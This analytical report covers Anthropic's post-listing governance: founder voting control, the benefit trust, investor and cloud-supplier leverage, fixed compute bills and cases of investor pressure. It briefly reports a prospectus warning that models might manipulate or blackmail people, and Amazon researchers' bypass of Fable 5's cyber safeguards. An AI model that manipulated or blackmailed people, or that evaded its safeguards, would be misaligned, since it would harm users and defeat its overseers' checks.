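### Does this protect safety?

Anthropic justifies its founders' control by saying in its filing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also said its structure would make an unwanted merger or a campaign to remove directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Anthropic has long worried about its technology falling into the wrong hands, which gives it a reason to resist a takeover even when shareholders would profit from it.

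The structure protects the company from impatient shareholders. If Anthropic delayed a model and investors holding 80% of Class A shares tried to replace every director they could, they would have 39.9% of the vote and lose. OpenAI's investors made their funding conditional on changes to its structure, and the company changed it. Anthropic's public shareholders have already invested, so they can't set similar conditions unless the company needs more money.

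It is much less clear that anyone could stop the founders. If they wanted to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the board could vote four to three for a delay, provided the trust's four seats were filled and its directors agreed with the trustees. The trustees could replace directors who disagreed. But on thezvi's reading, the founders could then overrule the trust with the employees' help, so the outcome would depend on which side the employees took.

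The staff might well side with the trustees, since many joined Anthropic for its mission and those with the most votes have pledged the most to charity. But their charities would also receive more if the share price rose. Most of OpenAI's staff, who also held valuable equity, threatened to leave in 2023 unless Altman returned.

The trustees might not object to a dangerous release in the first place. Four of the five seats are filled:

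- The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help manage GiveWell, which rates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and was once a foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, is a former chair of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

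The trustees are able people, and some know a great deal about institutions under strain, but none made a career in AI safety research, the field Anthropic lists first among those in which trustees should have expertise. Christiano, a former trustee, did, but he resigned in 2024 before taking a government job and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. thezvi called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its choice of directors fits that description. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Liddell was a finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors and later worked in Trump's White House. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee.

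The trustees own no shares, but the directors they choose do. Narasimhan's holding was worth about $14.6 million at the listing price. Hastings and Liddell had less than $1 million each, though Liddell and his wife were interested in buying up to $3 million more. These sums are small compared with the fortunes of the founders, who were each worth over $20 billion after the first day of trading, but only the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

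The columnist Michael Hiltzik argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* that the founders' control is designed to be "impregnable". He found it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety. He complained that Anthropic has replaced investor control with founder control, and he is right about the general vote.

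Whether the swap is bad for safety depends on who turns out to be more careful. The founders left OpenAI partly over safety, they held back Mythos, and Amodei has called for the industry to slow down. They could plausibly want a costly pause that a board majority of experienced business executives would reject, in which case the power to overrule the trust would help safety.

thezvi reads the S-1 as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors because Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. Many safety researchers consider this kind of self-improvement the most dangerous thing a lab could do. If they are right, the main threat comes from the founders' own strategy, and the votes that protect the founders from shareholders also protect that strategy.

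No public record shows the trust removing a director or the founders overruling the trust, so this analysis is based only on documents. The arrangement protects well against investors who want Anthropic to be less careful, but everyone else has to rely on the judgment of seven people.

### What buyers were told

In the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, 80 of 261 pages covered risks and fewer than 50 covered business figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. The draft said AI posed "existential risks to humanity" and that the company's models might manipulate or blackmail people.

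In the public version of the filing a month later, nearly 100 of 318 pages covered risk factors. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if companies did not develop and deploy it responsibly. It said it could not promise that its efforts to reduce these risks would succeed. thezvi thought the filing played down the danger and noted that it mostly treated controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem.

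Anthropic warned that its structure could produce decisions that conflict with shareholders' "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of Class A stock. As examples, it cited its limits on access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and its choice not to build image and video generators. The second was a fairly small sacrifice, because the company said it wanted the computing power for research as well as safety.

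It also told buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote", and that it expected to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future. Anyone who read the document knew that they could not direct the company and that their return would come almost entirely from selling their shares.

Some professional readers took the safety warnings as business warnings. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors was how misbehaving models would affect Anthropic's ability to grow. An investor with that worry would value safety work that kept the product reliable. The risk of human extinction barely affects the share price, because no investment would be worth anything if it happened.

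Safety advocates, by contrast, published an open letter calling the listing a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". At a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, Jacob Coxon called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. The advocates objected mainly to what the money would pay for, so no arrangement of voting rights could have satisfied them.

A narrower objection is that the managers of a listed company think about its share price every day, even if its shareholders have no power. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may want to sell more shares to help meet its computing bills. A low price would make both harder, so the founders would still have reason to want the price to go up, even though Class F protects them from losing a vote.

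### What buyers paid

Anthropic first offered the shares at $70 to $78, then sold them at $83 after receiving strong orders. They opened more than 30% higher, above $107, and closed the first day at $97.17. By that close, investors who received shares in the offering were about $14 billion ahead, which Anthropic and the selling shareholders would have received if they had sold at the closing price.

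Demand far exceeded supply. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, received about half of the roughly $10 billion of shares it had asked for, according to Hindustan Times. One small investor in Texas asked for 200 shares and got four. The Nasdaq composite index fell 2.3% that day. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, raising about $280 million at $83 a share. The same number of shares would have raised almost exactly $250 million at the middle of the original price range.

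By 24 November the shares had fallen below $83. They had recovered somewhat by 27 November, when Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, exercised options at about $1.30 a share and sold 830,000 shares at average prices of about $90 and $92. Rao (2026) reported this in *Form 4*, the notice executives file when they trade their own company's stock.

### Why the demand says little about safety

Investors had read the warnings and still wanted twice as many shares as they could get, but that demand doesn't show that they were happy to pay for a careful company. Class A buyers got the company's caution together with a business whose revenue had grown more than thirteenfold in a year, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Someone who thought Anthropic's caution would cost shareholders $100 billion could still have found the price attractive.

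Giving up votes is also common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of strong companies can probably demand extra votes more easily, so this doesn't show that the votes improve returns. But it does give investors a reason unrelated to safety to tolerate founder control.

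The trust's effect on the price is harder to assess. PitchBook (2026) had listed the trust's status and possible founder control among the uncertainties that the S-1 would resolve, and Axios had thought Anthropic's public benefit duty mattered more than OpenAI's foundation. If any of these put some buyers off, others took their place, and the price shows only the net result.

A sounder test would be how the shares respond to unexpected news about safety after the listing. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and unexpectedly delays a model, and analysts expect the delay to cost $40 billion in profit. The shares fall 5% on a day when the market falls 2%. If Anthropic usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, the market accounts for three percentage points of the fall. The other two points are worth $30 billion, which is $10 billion less than the expected loss of profit.

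That $10 billion might be what investors thought the extra caution was worth. They could value it for its own sake or because it made an expensive accident less likely, and we can't tell which from the price alone. A single event is also almost no evidence, because the stock fell from over $107 to under $83 within weeks while the company's governance stayed the same. Researchers would need many such announcements, from several listed labs, with independent estimates of the profit at stake.

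Shareholder votes could provide another test, though Anthropic's shareholders have not yet had to give their opinion. American companies have to publish the vote totals after each meeting. If someone put forward a safety proposal that would reduce profits, researchers could subtract the 50.1% and the founders' own shares to see how everyone else voted. Those other shareholders would risk little by supporting it, because their votes couldn't change the result unless the founders were deadlocked. But a fund manager who can't affect the outcome also has little reason to hide an opinion.

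## Cloud and chip companies as shareholders

Amazon and Google together own about 28.4% of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $425 billion at the listing valuation. They have almost no votes because they hold mainly Class N shares. People who bought shares in the listing own far less of the company and did get votes, but those votes will rarely matter. Outsiders still did not know the exact size of Amazon and Google's stake in June 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, expected the listing to reveal it.

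The two companies have other kinds of leverage over Anthropic. They rent it the computers it runs on, sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and have contracts that require it to keep paying them into the 2030s. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors. Their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with Anthropic's, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

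Chip companies make similar deals. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply the company with computing capacity worth more than $20 billion. Anthropic also raised $26 billion alongside its listing through a private placement, a sale of shares directly to chosen buyers. Those shares made up only about 1.7% of the company. If suppliers bought some of them, part of the money will return to those suppliers as payment for chips and cloud services.

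### Where one dollar goes

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. The US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, studied this partnership along with Google's and Microsoft's. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), calls the pattern "circular spending".

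Suppose Amazon invests $1 and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's servers. If the servers cost Amazon 60 cents to provide, Amazon ends up 60 cents poorer in cash and owns shares that cost it a dollar. Anthropic uses the servers to train and run Claude, which Amazon also sells to its own customers for a cut of the price. (The 60 cents is only illustrative. The FTC's staff found that some labs got much larger discounts than certain advertised ones, so the real margin may be thin.)

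If Anthropic's valuation rises, Amazon gains on the shares as well. In one quarter, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase "primarily from our nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic", as quoted by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic fails, Amazon loses the value of the shares but keeps the data centre. One cloud company in the FTC's study wrote internally that even if its partner defaulted, it would recover its building costs by renting the equipment to others or using it itself.

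In internal documents, one company listed the chance of a large cloud contract first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. This suggests that the investment and the cloud contract were linked, though at least one cloud company has said publicly that its own were separate deals, negotiated by separate teams.

By 2026 Amazon had invested or promised up to $33 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic owed Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. At least $77 billion of that has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that such arrangements reminded some people in Silicon Valley of the dot-com bubble. Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan Chase thought the worry was reasonable, although she thought today's companies had stronger finances.

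Cloud companies that resell a lab's models also keep a share of what customers pay. Partner fees and marketing together accounted for about 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The resellers' share is part of that 19%.

### What the regulators found

The FTC's staff read internal documents that the five companies supplied up to September 2024. They usually did not name the company behind a term, so a reader often can't tell whether it applied to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The main rights were:

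- Consultation: executives of at least one cloud company could advise the lab, and at least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
- Parity: one lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before it reached the partner's cloud, or keep a much better model for itself.
- Revenue: according to press reports, the cloud companies took a share of the labs' sales, including sales through the labs' own services.
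- Technology: several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the lab's models, training methods or code, in some cases with a right to sell products based on them. One company saw its partnership as a bridge until its own model caught up.
- Information: at least one cloud company saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One called the partnership a "crystal ball" for future computing needs.

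The parity term is the most clearly relevant to safety. A lab that wants to release a risky model gradually might start with a small group on its own service, where it can watch how people use the model. Under parity, it may first have to persuade its partner to accept an equally gradual release. The report describes no case where this happened, and says that companies used their rights to varying degrees.

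Partners' access to a lab's technology creates a different problem. If the lab refuses to build a product because it seems dangerous, a partner with the same methods and the right to use them could build it anyway.

The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

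Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the investors had gained "material influence", which its *Summary of phase 1 decision* describes as the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under UK merger law. The CMA thought Amazon's right to consult and advise Anthropic on significant business matters could, in principle, contribute to such influence. It also said a supply agreement could create influence by making a lab dependent on its partner, according to the blog Competition Intelligence (2024).

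The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because it had no power to review the deal. Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any UK market. Anthropic's sales have since grown so much that its UK sales are probably now above £70 million. The CMA also reviewed Google's investment in Anthropic but did not send it for an in-depth investigation.

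### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Microsoft acknowledged to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA investigated whether that influence had grown into actual control. It opened the investigation weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, because Microsoft might have played an important part in his return.

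Microsoft's formal powers over OpenAI were modest. It had no right to appoint a director, and its voting rights covered little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Earlier contracts allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit, but it never did. OpenAI's board did not warn it before dismissing Altman.

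Microsoft's contracts as supplier and licensee gave it far more influence over OpenAI. OpenAI had to run all its research and products on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. Days after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft could carry on the work even if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said.

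Exclusivity probably slowed OpenAI down at times. The FTC cites a 2024 report in The Information that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers. In January 2025 the companies relaxed the rule so that OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to host the service through which other businesses build on OpenAI's models. It also granted waivers that let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX.

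In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In reaching that conclusion, the CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's falling dependence on Microsoft for computing.

One clause limited Microsoft's licence for the sake of OpenAI's mission. It excluded AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. In theory, the board could have kept the most powerful systems from OpenAI's largest investor. But the clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to say AGI had arrived and Microsoft a financial reason to deny it. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had privately defined AGI as a system that could earn about $100 billion in profits.

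Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote these terms in October 2025, on the day OpenAI removed its limits on investor returns. An independent expert panel would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and cover systems built after AGI. Microsoft gave up its first claim on new computing contracts, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud and that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive.

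These changes made it harder for Microsoft to influence OpenAI by withholding servers. More importantly for safety, they also ended the board's power to deny Microsoft access to a system the board considered too dangerous to share.

### Anthropic's bills

Anthropic has avoided relying on a single cloud, but it has promised several suppliers very large sums. The figures in the first three rows below come from CNA, and those in the SpaceX row come from Hindustan Times. The monthly averages in the first three rows spread each sum evenly, though actual payments may start lower and rise.

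| Supplier | Sum | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1bn | Apr 2026–Jul 2033 | $1.3bn |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026–Apr 2036 | $0.9bn |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | Nov 2026–May 2033 | $0.4bn |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | About $3.1bn at full capacity |

The Google and Amazon sums are minimums. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote, and its Amazon contract has similar terms. Anthropic can leave the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

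The SpaceX deal is more flexible. In the September draft of the prospectus, it was worth up to $84.5 billion and could largely be canceled with 90 days' notice. That helps Anthropic if it wants to spend less. But if SpaceX has the same right, Elon Musk could withdraw a large part of a competitor's computing power within three months.

Anthropic also had about $161 billion of equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom. Published totals for all its commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the estimates published by October combined firm obligations with spending that might never happen, and that the October filing blacked out Anthropic's own total.

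Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could move work to Google's or Nvidia's chips. Moving takes time, though, because programmers have to rewrite software built for one company's chips. FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began.

### What a fixed bill does to a pause

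Anthropic mostly doesn't pay for computers by the hour, so it would save less by stopping training than a lab that does. At the averages in the table, a three-month pause would leave it owing about $7.7 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft and $9.3 billion to SpaceX. Cancelling the SpaceX deal on the first day would save nothing, because the notice period would last as long as the pause.

Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and well above the $81 billion it had reached by October. The cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June would cover that cost for about 15 months with no other income.

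Suppose Anthropic stops training a model for three months after a worrying test result. The training would have used $4 billion of computing, and the delay costs $3 billion in profit as customers move to rivals. If Anthropic paid only for the computing it used, it would end the quarter with $1 billion more cash than if it had kept training, though it would have to spend the $4 billion later. If its bill were fixed regardless of use, it would end the quarter $3 billion worse off.

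Anthropic could recover some of this by using the idle computers to serve customers. It runs its computing as one pool and says demand has consistently exceeded supply. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing. If it used half the idle capacity and earned $2 for each dollar that half cost, it would take in $4 billion, more than enough to cover the loss.

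Pausing therefore costs a lab least when customers want more of its existing models than it can provide. It becomes expensive when demand weakens, which could well happen if the lab pauses alone while competitors release better models. Having to withdraw a model already on sale costs even more, because the lab loses the revenue at once and may have nothing as good to offer instead.

The cloud companies have mixed incentives when it comes to a delay. Amazon collects its minimum payments whether or not Anthropic trains anything, so as a supplier it has little reason to object to a short pause. But as a shareholder and a reseller of Claude, it would rather have the new model. The strongest pressure against a delay probably comes from the cloud bill, which Anthropic has to pay even if neither Amazon nor Google complains.

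### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon, a strategic investor in Anthropic, acted as a check on the lab rather than hurrying it along. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, which it had described as safe for public use, Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way around some of the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the Trump administration, according to press reports summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

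Officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. When the talks failed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its underlying system, Mythos 5. The order barred all foreigners from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by blocking both models worldwide, and Amazon removed them from its cloud, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*.

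The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. Dario Amodei argued that it was a narrow bypass that did not open up the model's capabilities in general. Anthropic added that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. The head of Luta Security, a company that specialises in such flaws, also disputed that Amazon's researchers had broken the safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem and that the company had done nothing.

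They also disagree about the warning Anthropic received. A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down and had not told it beforehand of any threat to national security. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the same bypass, though it is unclear why they suspected this. Anthropic said nobody from the White House had raised Chinese access with it.

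Amazon has never confirmed the details of its role. It said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was responding to a request rather than reporting a company it partly owns.

Amazon's motives are unclear. The warning put its investment in Anthropic at risk and led it to lose two models it had been selling, so a wish to profit from Anthropic doesn't explain it. Amazon may have acted because it builds competing models, or because it sells cloud services to the government and to many companies that a cyberattack could hurt. It had also stayed publicly silent during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests it cared about good relations with the administration.

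Anthropic restored access in early July after reworking its safeguards, and said it would work more closely with the government on testing models before release, according to Hindustan Times. Whether the suspension prevented any harm depends on which account of the flaw is right, but no other investor in a frontier lab is known to have prompted a change in safety practice so quickly.

Amazon did this without using any shareholder right. Its researchers could test the model, officials would take its chief executive's calls, and the government had the legal power to act. A fund manager with the same number of shares would have had no one on staff who could find the flaw.

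## Investor pressure when a safety position costs money

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 was unusual because it made a lab more cautious at the investor's own expense. More often, caution threatens a lab's revenue or valuation, which gives investors a reason to oppose it. OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions between 2023 and 2026 that put large sums at risk, and there is good evidence of how investors responded to some of them.

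### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman in a video call. They were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned that day.

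The timing was bad for investors. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's staff that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its January valuation. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and, in planning documents from early 2023, set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

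None of OpenAI's investors could outvote the board, because the nonprofit controlled the company. But press reports said that Thrive, Khosla Ventures and other investors began pressing for Altman's return on Saturday, and that the share sale was in doubt without him. Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Mira Murati, the technology chief who had stepped in on Friday. Within hours, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft. *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) questioned on Monday morning whether Shear's appointment was only temporary.

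More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter that Monday threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Press reports said some investors were looking into suing the directors. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reported that Nadella said OpenAI's governance had to change and that "surprises are bad". Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) noted the next day that he still faced an internal investigation into his conduct.

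Microsoft's job offer probably put the most pressure on the directors, because seven hundred people can resign together more easily if they have somewhere to continue their work. Microsoft had the chips and a licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and it publicly offered to match the staff's pay. The directors had to reverse their decision or lose nearly everyone who worked for them. Press reports that weekend also said Microsoft had handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of which was due in instalments as cloud computing.

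Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed, Courthouse News reported. Microsoft helped to choose the replacements, although it had no right to appoint an OpenAI director at the time. Exhibits from the 2026 trial include a text thread in which Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed candidates. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire.

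The staff also had money at stake. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at January's valuation could expect about $3 million in Thrive's purchase, before dilution, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed. Time cited the employees' equity, along with Microsoft and the venture capitalists, in explaining Altman's return. But the employees had other reasons to sign the letter. The board had given them no evidence against Altman, and the letter complained that directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Nobody can tell from the 700 signatures how many employees were protecting their shares. Thrive's purchase went ahead a few months later.

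### Why the board acted

The directors' known reasons for dismissing Altman fit poorly with the common description of the crisis as a fight between a board that cared about safety and investors who cared about money. Shear, who took Altman's job but had no part in his dismissal, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board asked to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that there had been a breakdown in trust, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not caused the dismissal. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

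Toner gave a fuller account that May. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back Claude. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the other directors a long memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other.

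Each account comes from someone with an interest in the dispute. WilmerHale investigated the former directors for the board that replaced them, while Toner and Sutskever had voted for the dismissal. They mostly agree that the issue was honesty. Honesty bears on safety because directors can't supervise safety checks if the chief executive's statements about those checks are unreliable. But the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, so the episode doesn't show whether investors would have overruled it for doing that.

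At least one OpenAI investor believed he was opposing a safety faction. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, wrote that the directors' devotion to effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI. If other investors shared his view, a future board that really did act over safety could expect the same reaction.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic refused Saudi investment in 2024 on national security grounds, according to press reports at the time. FTX's administrators also excluded Saudi buyers that year. Dario Amodei had argued that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI, so who funded the company was directly relevant to its safety position.

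Dario Amodei changed course in July 2025, writing in a memo to staff, which Wired obtained, that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf states. He estimated that investors there had $100 billion or more to put into AI and said that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without them. He admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and that he wasn't happy about it.

Amodei also described how investors could gain influence without asking for it. A fund that might invest again has "soft power", he wrote, because the company will hesitate to refuse it. He worried that the largest sums would come with demands, such as building data centres in the region, and he still considered building them there a security risk. He proposed taking as much purely financial investment as Anthropic could get without such conditions, and refusing any further demands.

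Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round two months later. MGX, from Abu Dhabi, was one of several firms that co-led the $30 billion round in February 2026. Anthropic didn't publish how much either invested.

Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf investment is the clearest case of a lab changing its position to get investors' money, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so himself. But there is no sign that a Gulf fund pressed him to do it. Other labs were already raising money in the region, and Amodei thought Anthropic couldn't keep up with them unless it did the same. The investors had influence because they had money that competition made hard to refuse. It is harder to know whether Anthropic has since resisted any demands from them, because outsiders would only hear about a demand if someone leaked it.

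### The promise to pause

In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if safeguards fell short. Instead, it would publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, and would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic rewrote the policy twelve days after announcing its $30 billion round. An investor who wanted the promise removed had a good opportunity to ask during the round, but there is no report that anyone did. OpenAI's investors had put their demands in writing, with a deadline and a penalty. Anthropic's investors had already promised the money when the policy changed, though the company could have told them about the change privately beforehand.

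Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, blamed competition, telling Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while others raced ahead. A company would rather say this than admit that its shareholders had complained, so his explanation needs support from other sources.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta made similar retreats on safety, though their funding differs greatly. OpenAI depends on outside investors, DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta pays for most of its AI from advertising, with Mark Zuckerberg controlling the shareholder vote. Competition can explain a change at all three labs, while pressure from venture investors can't.

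If Anthropic had competitors but no outside shareholders, it would still have lost ground by pausing alone, and its founders would still have thought that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier to do any good. If it had investors but no competitors, a pause would have postponed some revenue, but customers would have had nowhere else to go. The promise to pause looks much harder to keep in the first case than in the second.

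In practice, investor pressure is hard to separate from competitive pressure, because a lab that falls behind will struggle to raise its next round. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure, but he could have meant pressure from customers, rivals or shareholders. Dubach adds that rivals have less reason to copy a lab's safety practices once that lab starts winning their customers. If so, commercial success weakens Anthropic's main argument for competing.

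### The Pentagon's demand

Three days after Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, it lost its government business because it would not drop two other limits. It did not allow the US military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Emails a court released on 30 June show that Anthropic's chief executive ruled out the same two uses throughout the negotiations.

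The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses". Its officials said the limits were unnecessary because the law already restricted both activities. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military had offered to acknowledge those laws in writing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO*. Anthropic replied that the wording would have let the military ignore the safeguards.

Anthropic was not refusing all military work. Two sources told CBS News that US forces used Claude in an attack on Iran, and Amodei told investors that the company had "never questioned specific military operations".

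On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that keeps a supplier out of military contracts. OpenAI signed its own classified deal with the Pentagon the same day. Altman said it contained the same two prohibitions.

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of its annualized revenue as of early March. The designation put far more revenue at risk because Hegseth claimed that all government contractors would have to stop using Claude throughout their businesses. Anthropic said he had no power to order this. Business customers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $15 billion on an annualized basis. If Hegseth was right and a fifth of that came from government contractors, Anthropic stood to lose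 $3 billion a year.

### What Anthropic's investors did

The Reuters account and Albergotti's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026), both published on 4 March, seem at first to conflict.

Seven people told Reuters that investors were trying to contain the dispute, which one person called "an ego and diplomacy problem". Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy of Amazon and other major investors, and executives had also heard from Lightspeed and Iconiq. Some investors were contacting people they knew in the Trump administration. They told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a settlement, above all one that prevented the supply-chain designation.

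Albergotti wrote that the investors did not defend Anthropic in public. Two people briefed on a recent meeting between Hegseth and Jassy said that Jassy declined to take the company's side when they discussed it. Amazon sells cloud services to the government, so it had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel, although Anthropic was the largest user of its AI chips. But the investors' silence doesn't tell us much about their loyalty, because one said that speaking up might inflame the dispute and another said that Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet.

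Neither account mentions an investor asking Anthropic to give up the two limits. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei could no longer be seen to give in, because he would alienate core employees and the consumers who had come to Claude because of his stand. They had concluded that yielding might cost more than holding out, so they could accept the position for ordinary commercial reasons, without sacrificing a return.

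Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store by 2 March, ahead of ChatGPT. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks, an increase of 25 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. The dispute may well have caused the downloads, but it probably explains little of the extra revenue. Most of that revenue comes from businesses, and demand for Claude Code had been growing quickly before the dispute became public.

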